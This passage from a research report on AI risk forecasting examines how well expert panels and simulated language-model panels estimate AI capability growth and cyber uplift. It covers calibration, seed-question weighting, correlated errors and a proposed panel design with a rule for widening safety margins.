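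Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its pilot, matters most for cyber thresholds, and the median forecast for it was 20 points too low. Part of the error came from the starting score. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The revenue question also used an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. A developer's panel could also forecast too low if its starting score came from a test that under-elicited the model.

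The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. The median respondent put the chance at 30%. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues concluded in May that nobody could settle the question, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. A developer that wants to score its panel should use a test that the company can't redefine during the forecast period.

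### A wrong median and a narrow range

Suppose two experts forecast how much task length will grow in the next six months. The first gives a median of 2.8 times and a 95% value of 5.3, and the second gives a median of 4 and a 95% value of 4.5. Growth turns out to be 5 times. The second expert had the better median, but the first would have set the better margin. If serious harm is expected at 40 hours, a developer using the first expert's 95% value would act at 7.5 hours, and a model just below that level would reach about 38 hours. A developer using the second expert's 95% value would act at 8.9 hours, and a model just below that level would reach about 44 hours.

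A range that is too narrow is therefore more dangerous than a poor median. A developer can tolerate a poor median if the upper quantile is still above the truth, because the actual risk is then roughly the risk it accepted. But if the range stops too low, the developer may believe it is accepting a 5% risk when the actual risk is 20% or 40%. A median that is far too low also lowers the upper quantile, unless the expert has allowed for being wrong.

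Most of the surprises on the standing panel show only that the experts' medians were wrong. An expert whose median for LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% may still have given 33% a reasonable chance, and nobody has published how often the panel's ranges contained the outcomes. The closest available evidence is Todd's assessment of five of his own forecasts. Three outcomes were within his range or on course to be, and his other two forecasts were much too low. If he used the panel's 25% and 75% quantiles, about half the outcomes should fall inside his ranges, so three out of five is no sign of overconfidence. However, both misses were underestimates, the kind of error that matters for safety.

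The AI Digest data are more informative. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost exactly the 80% that respondents claimed and much better than most of Cooke's experts did on their seed questions. (The share for OSWorld may be slightly off, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% after first publishing the results.) On revenue, however, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

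The upper ends of the ranges did worse than these figures suggest. An 80% range should leave a 10% chance that the outcome falls above it and a 10% chance that it falls below. The median revenue forecast was so far below the outcome that nearly all the misses must have been ranges that stopped too low. That means about 40% of the ranges ended below the outcome, when only 10% should have. The same reasoning gives nearly 30% for Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the misses were probably ranges that started too high, which would have delayed a developer somewhat without reducing safety.

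Seven outcomes from a single year are a small test, however many people forecast them. One more breakthrough in 2025 could have made most of the ranges wrong at once. Giving a range was also optional. On RE-Bench, only 149 of 380 respondents gave a usable one, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

So there is much stronger evidence that forecasters' medians on AI were wrong than that their ranges were too narrow. The upper ends were most clearly too low in the superforecasters' forecasts in the 2022 tournament and in the AI Digest forecasts for revenue and Cybench.

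A developer can avoid some of this by using the whole panel's distribution instead of a typical member's. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in LEAP's answers to experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% to disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, the combined distribution is about 1.4 times as wide as one expert's. The extra width would help only if some members expected fast growth, as they did on LiveCodeBench Pro, where a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

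### Would a trend line have done better?

A developer could extend the recent trend instead of consulting a panel. This would have worked well in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, and individual forecasters beat neither. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

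This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule did well for that reason, and it would be useless for AI benchmarks. But there is some evidence that extending trends would have helped with benchmarks too. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, and thinks the median was too low partly because people didn't extend the existing trend.

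But forecasters have to choose where a trend line starts. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast growth halfway between the old trend and the new one, which turned out to be too slow. The choice of trend also affects the safety margin. If task length doubles every seven months instead of every four, the developer in the earlier example could wait until it reaches 22 hours, rather than 14, before acting, but could not have determined from the data available at the time which rate to use.

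The choice of scale also matters. Todd writes that he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A straight line on a logarithmic scale must also fail as scores approach 100%. Elaborate projections can also contain mistakes. The AI Futures Project published a curve for METR's 80% time horizon in the supporting material for *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also by the AI Futures Project, finds that progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that the model should have produced.

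Trend lines also miss sudden jumps. When the AI Digest survey opened, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. Three weeks later OpenAI announced o3 with a reported score of 24%, which already exceeded the median forecast for the end of the following year. No trend line through the earlier scores would have predicted that jump, and one that included it would have been too high, because the best score rose only to 41% over the next twelve months. Respondents who answered after the announcement also forecast too high, and in Epoch AI's review the writer admits that he had found 75% plausible.

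Even a well-chosen line gives only a central forecast. To get a 95% value, a developer could plan for the largest capability growth in any past six-month period, but with three years of data this margin would usually be too small. Three years contain only six such periods. If growth in each period is independent and follows the same distribution, there is a 74% chance (0.95⁶) that all six fall below the true 95% quantile.

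On this evidence, the developer should start from the faster of the plausible trends and ask experts how far growth might depart from it. Experts have added little to the central forecast, but they can know about things past scores don't reflect, such as an untested tool or a new training method.

### Whether growth will speed up

A lasting acceleration would damage a safety margin more than any other departure from the trend. Forecasters have particularly considered one possible cause, AI taking over AI research. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on this with 8 people experienced in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters.

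The survey measured progress as growth in "effective compute", meaning how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds algorithms that need half as much, effective compute grows fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%.

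METR then asked how these answers would change if AI systems reached certain results:

| Assumed result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on RE-Bench's day-long tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% | Some remained much more sceptical |

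RE-Bench made little difference to the forecasts because many participants already expected AI to pass it by 2027. Success on month-long projects closed most of the gap between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. A developer could use such answers to choose its tests, since a result that wouldn't change anyone's forecast makes a poor threshold.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but they still disagreed.

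METR calls these results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, participants' answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 to 2028, so the outcome is still open. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this is less than a threefold acceleration, and the finding covers one company and uses a different measure.

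Small changes in the probability of acceleration can have a large effect on a margin. For example, the panel with median growth of 2.8 times in six months had a 95% value of 5.3. If growth tripled in speed, the median would rise to 2.8 cubed, or about 22 times. If the panel adds a 3% chance that this happens before the next test, the 95% value rises only to about 6, and the developer should act at 6.6 hours. If the chance is 8%, the accelerated case is enough to fill the whole top 5% of the forecast. The 95% value is then somewhere between 15 and 20, depending on the spread the analyst assumes for that case, and the developer should act at between 2 and 2.7 hours.

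## Whether a record on answerable questions carries over to AI's unanswered ones

A developer can score its panel's estimates of how fast task length grew. It also needs to know how much harm the next model would make possible, but it may never learn the true answer. To apply scores from the first question to the second, Cooke's method assumes, as Hanea and Nane acknowledge, that performance on seed questions predicts performance on target questions. For AI, this assumption is reasonable for some target questions but has almost no evidence behind it for others.

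The direct evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. From 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a four-year tournament in forecasting political, economic and military events, most of which resolved within 12 months. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe how their team grouped the best forecasters from one year together the next year, without telling them. That group was the most accurate each time, although its lead was not statistically significant. The result suggests that skill carries over to new questions of the same kind, but it can't show whether skill carries over to questions that never resolve. Hanea and colleagues share the concern of two critics, Bolger and Rowe, that hardly anyone has checked performance weights against the questions a study was actually meant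 to answer.

In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), Hemming, Hanea and colleagues added Cooke's weights to the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI also uses, for 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. They found that the weights can improve a group's estimates, but that nobody can count on this in advance.

### What makes a seed question relevant

A seed question should come from the same field as the target question, require the same kind of reasoning and cover a similar time span. Hanea and Nane treat past data from a neighbouring field as a last resort, and they warn against seeds that test memory. A good seed requires an expert to combine several uncertainties, as the target does.

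A good record on one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who gave better ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between those quantities. An AI panel needs both skills. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may still misjudge whether a criminal group that has working malware will also get past a hospital's defences.

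Matching the time span is the hardest condition to meet. A record of six-month forecasts supports trusting another six-month forecast, but in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions resolved by 2025 had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100.

Four sources could supply seeds for an AI panel:

| Candidate seed | Wait for the answer | Target it supports best | Where the match is poor |
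|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished result on an existing benchmark | Days or weeks | What a model can do with better tools | Benchmark tasks are tidier than real attacks |
| Time horizon of the next model | Months | Task length at the next review | Software work may not track hacking skill |
| Result of an unpublished uplift trial | Months | Chance that a novice completes one step | Harmless tasks and older models |
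| Yearly count of incidents or losses | About a year | Number of attacks and damage per attack | Incomplete records of familiar attacks |

The time horizon is the best of these for setting a growth margin, because each target question becomes a seed question at the next review. In January the developer asks experts how long a task models will be able to complete in July, and in July it scores their answers. The developer has to assume little more than that an expert's skill carries over from one half-year to the next.

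Uplift trials are the best available source of seed questions for judgments about harm, but they are rare and slow. Questions about incident counts can test whether an expert knows how many attackers there are and how often they succeed today. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its standing panel about cybercrime losses and the likelihood of a smaller-scale harm event caused by AI, so some usable questions of this kind exist.

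*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related exercise in which 22 participants who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 worked together. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Such questions help the panel see what an outcome would mean for the target, whereas seed questions help the analyst measure how well an expert states her uncertainty. A question about the result of an uplift trial with a new model could do both, which makes it especially valuable.

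### Targets with no close seed

The developer might want to know the chance that its model enables a first-of-its-kind attack, such as one that shuts down hospitals across a whole country. No past case exists to use as a seed question. Other unprecedented events could serve as seeds, but they would separate the experts very slowly. Suppose ten different unprecedented attacks could each happen next year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none is 90% if each has a 1% chance, and 35% if each has a 10% chance. A year with no attacks would therefore do little to show whether an expert who estimated 1% or one who estimated 10% was right.

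The format is also a problem because Cooke's usual scores apply to quantities, such as a test score or a number of attacks, and this target is an event that either happens or doesn't. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two types in one study and note that scoring experts reliably on events takes many more seed questions.

The developer could split the attack into steps, as SaferAI does, and test part of the estimate by finding seed questions for the steps that resemble trials or past incidents. But an attack without precedent may succeed by a route that nobody put in the model, and a good record on the known steps gives no information about how likely that is.

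### Ten benchmarks may be worth three or four

The calibration score treats each seed question as independent evidence, but seed questions about AI often aren't independent. If a new training method raises all the benchmark scores more than the field expected, most of the true values will fall in every expert's upper bins. With ten benchmark seeds, the score would then count roughly the same surprise ten times.

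Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, works out how much such dependence matters. The paper, from October 2026, divides the number of seeds, N, by a "design effect", δ, to get the effective number of independent seeds. For a group of seeds that are all equally correlated, the formula comes to:

δ = 1 + (N − 1) × h

Here h depends on ρ, the correlation between an expert's surprises on any two seeds. In Cooke's format, h is about 0.08 when ρ is 0.25 and about 0.21 when ρ is 0.5. h is smaller than ρ because sorting the answers into four bins loses some of the correlation.

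Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between seeds, δ is 2.9 for ten benchmark seeds, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more benchmark seeds hardly helps, since a hundred would be worth only 4.6.

The usual test ignores dependence between seed questions, so it gives well-calibrated experts low scores too often. Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering strongly dependent seeds. A sound test would score 5% of them below 0.05. The usual test scored 14% of them below 0.05 with ten seeds and 68% with a hundred, because it treated each additional seed as independent evidence even though the result mostly repeated those of earlier seeds.

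### A worked correction

One of Calleo's examples is a panel of six experts on oil markets and economic growth. Its 20 seeds included growth rates for a leading economy, the OECD countries and the world in the same three periods, so one economic shock could move many of the answers. The expert labelled D had the best calibration score:

- The usual statistic, 2N·I, is 11.23, which gives a calibration score of 0.011.
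- The estimated design effect is 1.83, so the 20 seeds are worth 20 / 1.83 = 10.9.
- Dividing the statistic by the design effect gives 11.23 / 1.83 = 6.14, and the score rises to 0.105.

A more exact version that uses simulation gives 0.107. The original analysis gave D all the weight. After the correction, a second expert, B, gets 16.5%, and the other four still get none.

Calleo's correction assumes that the surprises are jointly normal after a change of scale, and that two seeds are less correlated the more they differ in region, period and type of quantity. The data don't determine how far this dependence reaches, so the analysis sets a limit. Under other reasonable choices, the 20 seeds are equivalent to between 7.8 and 13.6 independent ones, and D's score ranges from 0.057 to 0.212, always above 0.05. B drops out again if the correlation depends only on region.

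Dependence between seeds also affects how we should read the older evidence. In the 45 published studies that Calleo re-examined, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. If dependence halved the effective number of seeds, the share would be 53%. Nobody has estimated the design effect for most of those studies, but some of the overconfidence in Cooke's panels may be shared bad luck. The cross-validation tests have a similar weakness. When an analyst splits dependent seeds at random, the same surprise appears in both parts, and experts who happened to be right about it do well in both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together when splitting them.

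The correction makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't seem to improve the forecasts. In the simulations, corrected weights did about as well as the usual ones or slightly worse. The correction also can't distinguish a surprise that hit everyone from a bias that everyone shares, because both push the true values into the same bins. If a whole AI panel forecasts too little progress in one year, a developer should treat the error as bias when setting the margin, because excusing a real bias as bad luck may delay safeguards until it is too late, while the opposite mistake only brings them in a little early.

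### Records from an earlier generation of models

An expert may have earned a good record because she understood why one generation of models improved. If the next generation improves for other reasons, her record reflects a skill that no longer applies. Someone who did well before 2024 by extending the existing trend would have underestimated progress once it sped up.

Continued scoring can keep forecasters' records current. The team that Hanea and colleagues describe chose its best group again from each year's results, so no forecaster could stay in it because of older results alone. Forecasters may also keep the habit of giving honest ranges after their detailed knowledge of a particular model goes out of date, since the habit depends partly on remembering how often they have been wrong. The team's data provide little evidence on whether this habit lasts, because only eight of its 150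 participants returned every year.

A panel scored only on the last six months, however, would have few seeds, and most would depend on the same handful of model releases. A fair compromise would be to use two years of results and publish the latest year's scores separately. Readers could then see a sharp fall in the latest scores before it had much effect on the weights.

### Experts who share the same sources

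Agreement among ten experts is weaker evidence than it may seem to the developer if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as that of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent experts, and even a thousand such experts would be equivalent to fewer than two.

AI experts could make the same errors for many reasons. They read the same papers and watch the same model releases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, and news of such a failure quickly reaches the whole field. Many experts also work for the companies whose models they are judging. Some of these employees are on the standing panel because Murphy and colleagues recruited the people policymakers would be most likely to consult.

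Screening by credentials doesn't solve this, because credentials rarely identify the most accurate expert, a point on which Hemming and colleagues agree with Colson and Cooke. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, admitted people with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. It also sought a mix of regions, specialities and employers, which should help.

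Hanea and colleagues found about the same dependence between participants' answers before and after discussion, which is evidence against some researchers' worry that letting experts talk makes shared error worse. Most people who changed their minds moved towards the truth, but without a control group the study couldn't rule out that answering twice alone produced the improvement. Discussion therefore looks safe, but it doesn't remove the errors experts already had. To address those, the developer needs panel members from outside the industry and seed questions from several years.

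Incentives are harder to deal with, because they may affect only the targets. An employee loses nothing by forecasting next year's cybercrime losses honestly, but a high estimate of uplift could delay her employer's product. Hanea and Nane mention putting seeds and targets in random order, so that experts can't easily spot the seeds that are predictions. This would help with growth questions, where seeds and targets look alike, but less with a question about viruses, because its importance is obvious. For that question, the developer should publish employees' answers separately from everyone else's.

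### Caution that passes for calibration

A test of calibration may favour people who give wide ranges for everything. Suppose a cautious expert is asked how many of the 100 hacking tasks the model will solve. She gives a median of 50 and a 90% range of 20 to 80, and is equally vague on ten seed questions. All ten true values fall inside her 90% ranges, five above her medians and five below. Only nine should have fallen inside, but her calibration score is still 0.55 because ten questions are too few to show that her ranges are too wide.

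Cooke's method addresses this with an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The cautious expert's information score is 0.23, so the product of her calibration and information scores is 0.12. Expert A, who was well calibrated with much narrower ranges, had a product of 0.86. In a panel of these two, the cautious expert would get only 13% of the weight.

She does better when the others are overconfident. An expert whose ranges were as narrow as A's but contained only six of the ten true values would have a product of about 0.11, slightly below hers. Hemming and colleagues point out that some scoring rules penalize overconfidence more than caution, and that decision-makers should check whether this suits their problem. It mostly suits a safety margin. A developer that relied on her 95% value of 80 would strengthen its safeguards at once, since it expects serious harm at 60.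 That might be premature, but relying on a range that stops too low would be worse.

Narrow ranges are not a sign of knowledge either. Hanea and colleagues found very little evidence that greater confidence went with greater accuracy among tournament participants who had answered at least 20 questions. The main drawback of a uniformly cautious expert is that she can't tell the developer which of two models is more dangerous. The analyst can detect uniform caution by checking whether her ranges are narrower on the seed questions where her medians were close to the true values.

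### A study that nobody seems to have run

A limited search in October 2026 found no published study of AI risk that weights human experts by their scores on seed questions. The closest is the laboratory survey, whose organisers identified the 15 most accurate forecasters and reported their estimates separately. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting as a standard method in other high-stakes fields, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to language models that answer test questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, still lists expert elicitation methods among the field's open questions.

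The following design is a construction from this literature. Its numbers are starting points that a pilot would have to test.

The panel has twelve experts who answer the questions, the most in the range of five to twelve that Hemming and colleagues consider useful. No more than three come from any one company, and at least four have no financial stake in AI. Two other specialists write and check the seed questions but don't answer them. Experts skip any seed question whose result their employer already has, and the analyst adjusts the scores so that all experts have the same effective number of seeds.

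**The seeds.** The panel gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 18 seeds, three more than the minimum that Hanea and Nane recommend. They come in six groups of three:

| Group of three seeds | Answers arrive after |
|---|---|
| Gains from giving existing models better tools, already measured but unpublished | 1 month |
| Time horizons of three developers' next models | 3 to 6 months |
| Best scores on three hacking tests | 6 months |
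| Success rates in a laboratory uplift trial | 6 to 12 months |
| Success rates in a hacking uplift trial | 6 to 12 months |
| Ransomware reports, cybercrime losses and AI incidents over a year | 12 months |

If surprises have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the 18 seeds provide as much information as about 13 independent ones. The first three groups all depend on how fast models improve, so treating them as one group of nine may be more realistic, which lowers the total to about 9. If all 18 seeds were benchmark scores with the same correlation, the total would be only 4.

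Experts give the same three quantiles for about a dozen targets, including task length at the next review, the hacking score that attackers could reach with the best tools, and the yearly number of successful attacks if a more capable model were available. They estimate the chance of a first-of-its-kind attack outside the scored part, with written reasons, and an independent panel challenges them as in a SSHAC study.

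The analyst weights the experts equally for the first year, until at least 15 seed questions have answers. She then calculates performance weights and tests them by leaving out one whole group of seed questions at a time. If the performance weights do no better than equal weights on the left-out groups, she keeps equal weights. Hemming and colleagues consider this check the main benefit of scoring, whichever weighting does better. Every six months the panel answers nine new seed questions, and the analyst drops results more than two years old.

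**The widening rule.** The developer counts a miss whenever a growth result exceeds the combined 95% value. Suppose six such results arrive in a half-year and the misses are independent. The table compares a panel whose 95% values are right with one whose values are too low as often as the AI Digest respondents' were on Cybench:

| | Chance of at least one miss in six | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
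| True miss rate of 5% | 26% | 3% |
| True miss rate of 30% | 88% | 58% |

Waiting for two misses would avoid most false alarms, but it would overlook the bad panel in 40% of half-years. For serious harms, one miss should be enough to widen the margin, and two should prompt a review of the panel. If the seed questions are not independent, double misses would be more common than the table shows, even for a good panel.

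The developer widens the next forecast according to how far the last one missed. Suppose the panel forecast median growth of 2.8 times with a 95% value of 5.3, and task length grew 7.2 times. On a logarithmic scale, the result was 1.5 times as far from the median as the 95% value was, so the developer widens the next forecast by the same factor. If the panel now gives a median of 2.5 and a 95% value of 4, the widened 95% value is 2.5 × (4/2.5)^1.5, or about 5.1. If serious harm is expected at a task length of 40 hours, the developer acts at 7.9 hours instead of 10.

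It removes the extra width only after 12 growth results in a row without a miss, which takes about a year. A panel with the right 95% values has a 54% chance of managing that, while one with a 30% miss rate has just over a 1% chance. The developer should publish the rule before the first results arrive, because a company that has just seen a miss has an incentive to call it a fluke.

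## Whether language models can stand in for the expert panel

A developer may release another model before a human panel finishes its estimates. SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts took weeks or months to estimate uplift for one ransomware scenario. Simulated panels, in which a language model plays each expert, can answer the same questions in minutes. They would be useful for setting a margin if they accurately estimated both the middle and the upper end of the possible harm.

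### How a simulated panel works

Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, of a German research centre for information security, describe the procedure in *Scalable Delphi*, first published in February 2026:

1. The operator writes a persona for each simulated expert. The cyber panels have five, including a malware engineer, a threat analyst and a compliance officer.
2. The language model answers the question separately for each persona, using the evidence a human panel would get, and produces an estimate with written reasons.
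3. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and arguments without saying which persona produced them.
4. Each persona receives the summary and produces a revised estimate.
5. A program averages the revised estimates.

Suppose the first estimates of a criminal group's chance of success are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 60%, an average of 42%. If the highest estimate drops to 45% after the summary and the others don't change, the panel's answer becomes 39%.

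When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with GPT-5.1, the run cost $11 and took 11 minutes. That makes it practical to rerun a panel for every new model, or to remove one piece of evidence and see how much the answer changes.

### Why a high correlation isn't calibration

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions of all the agents. Across three benchmarks (Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym) and two language models, the correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

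The estimates also depended on the evidence the models were given. Without names and descriptions, the correlation on Cybench fell to about zero or below. On BountyBench it was still about 0.82, because the remaining numbers revealed much of the answer. Memorised results don't seem to explain the performance on Cybench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to state its scores from memory.

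A high correlation means the panel put the agents in roughly the right order, with roughly the right spacing. If four agents score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and a panel estimates 30, 40, 50 and 60, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every estimate is 20 points too high. In this test the estimates were also close to the actual scores, with average errors on Cybench of under 5 points according to a revised version of the paper.

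But calibration in Cooke's sense concerns the ranges, and a safety margin depends on how often the truth exceeds the 95% value. The revised version is less encouraging on this point, finding that the spread of a simulated panel's answers shows where uncertainty is greatest but not how great it is. In the ransomware study, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task before the mediator's summary and by only 0.5 afterwards. The same persona on two models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and a developer would learn more about the uncertainty by comparing models from different companies.

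The hidden scores were also easier to estimate than a real target. One persona put GPT-4o at about 30% because the model was weaker than an agent that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. There are no comparable known results to use when estimating the damage that next year's model will enable.

### Agreement with people

Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with SaferAI's 2025 pilot, in which two groups of experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points in their estimates of how much AI would help criminals deploy malware. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from one of those groups, Group A, by only 5.0 points.

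This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was right, because nobody has settled the dispute between the two groups. If GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of Group A, it must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B on average.

On other questions the choice of language model matters more than any resemblance to people. The table shows median estimates from the ransomware study for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last row multiplies the two above it:

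| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts a year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

A regulator willing to accept 20,000 attempts a year would see no need for action based on the human or GPT-5.1 estimates, but Opus 4.1's estimate is almost eight times that limit. Both simulated panels mentioned the same obstacles to criminals, such as law enforcement, so their written reasons don't explain the gap between their estimates.

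The simulated panels also differed from human experts on a subject outside AI. In a repeat of a study of melting ice sheets that used Cooke's method, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 mm, compared with the human median of 120 mm.

The revision round can make a panel's estimates worse, as happened in the ransomware study. The worksheet gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment among those who do, $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average payment, but four of the five personas on each model started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. On Opus 4.1, the fifth persona used the right figure and estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, that persona lowered its answer to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording and ran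 the panels again, every first estimate for the easiest task was within 6% of $550,000. A human panel can make the same mistake, but few organisers could reconvene it the same afternoon.

### How SaferAI's simulated experts differed

SaferAI used simulated experts for eight of its nine cyber scenarios, so their errors affect most of its results. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. Murray and colleagues could compare them with the human panel on the one scenario that both had estimated. (Fritz worked on this study as well as on *Scalable Delphi*, so the two aren't fully independent.)

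For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The lower estimates may be the accurate ones, but a developer that used them would set its threshold at a higher capability and act later.

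The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves than the human experts did. They were worse at giving wider ranges when their estimates were far from the average. They sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one, which is inconsistent because the question assumed that an AI able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones. The human experts had an advantage in avoiding this inconsistency because they saw all the tasks at once.

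For setting a safety margin, the most serious difference between the human and simulated panels is in the upper tail. The human panel's distribution of total damage had a heavier tail when the assumed AI was more capable, which makes sense for abilities nobody has yet seen, but the simulated panel's distribution showed no clear pattern.

In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Part of the decrease came from the simulated experts' stated view that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. The rest came from their narrow, symmetrical ranges. Suppose the damage without AI has a median of 100 but a mean of 150 because of a long upper tail. If a simulated expert estimates 110 with AI and gives a symmetrical range, the mean falls by 27% even though the median rises.

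### Cooke-style weights for language models

A developer could give more weight to the models that do best on seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, from July 2026, tries this on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The authors, Jiawei Zheng and Jiazhen Zhang, call their weights "Cooke-style", but they don't use his calibration and information scores. Each model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and its score in a subject is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

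s = average of ln p(correct answer), and w = exp(s) / Σ exp(s), summed over the models

With this formula, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities for the correct answers. If that mean is 0.8 for one model and 0.4 for another, the first gets two-thirds of the weight and the second gets one-third. Cooke's weights fall much faster as performance gets worse.

With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted combination got 87.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model did slightly better, at 88.0%, but made almost twice as many confident mistakes. The weighted combination scored 85.9% with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty. Five were too few to justify separate weights for each subject, since one set of weights for all subjects scored higher, at 86.5%.

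Weighting helped most when Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to three real models. In one test, the artificial experts were reliable in general but confidently wrong about economics. The combined answers were right on 67% of the economics questions with equal weights and 89% with subject-specific weights. This improvement was possible because the seed questions included some on economics.

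Answering exam questions is very different from quantifying risk. Each question has a short list of possible answers, one of which is known to be right, and the seed questions come from the same exam as the target questions. We can't tell from 88% accuracy on such questions whether a model's 95th percentile for next year's ransomware losses is high enough. The method could apply to risk if the seeds were quantities such as benchmark scores and incident counts, and the models gave quantiles as people do.

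### Whether 241 models are 241 experts

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put one question to 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026. It asked for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. AI researchers had answered the same question in an earlier survey:

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
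|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' close agreement is less impressive than it would be among independent experts. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' training. If so, asking 241 models is closer to reading 241 summaries of the same literature. As with human experts who share sources, correlated errors could make them only about as informative as two independent ones.

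Newer models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among the newer half and 5.5 among the older half. This could be because they know more or because their training data overlaps more, and one question without a known answer isn't enough to tell which. The more expensive models gave higher estimates, with a typical model giving about 7% at the cheap end and 13% at the expensive end. A developer could therefore change the panel's estimate by choosing cheaper or more expensive models.

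### Forecasting against the best people

The best evidence for using language models comes from questions whose answers later become known. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on events that haven't happened yet. According to Epoch AI, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and the rest from databases, such as economic statistics. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of the leading systems, Cassi, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

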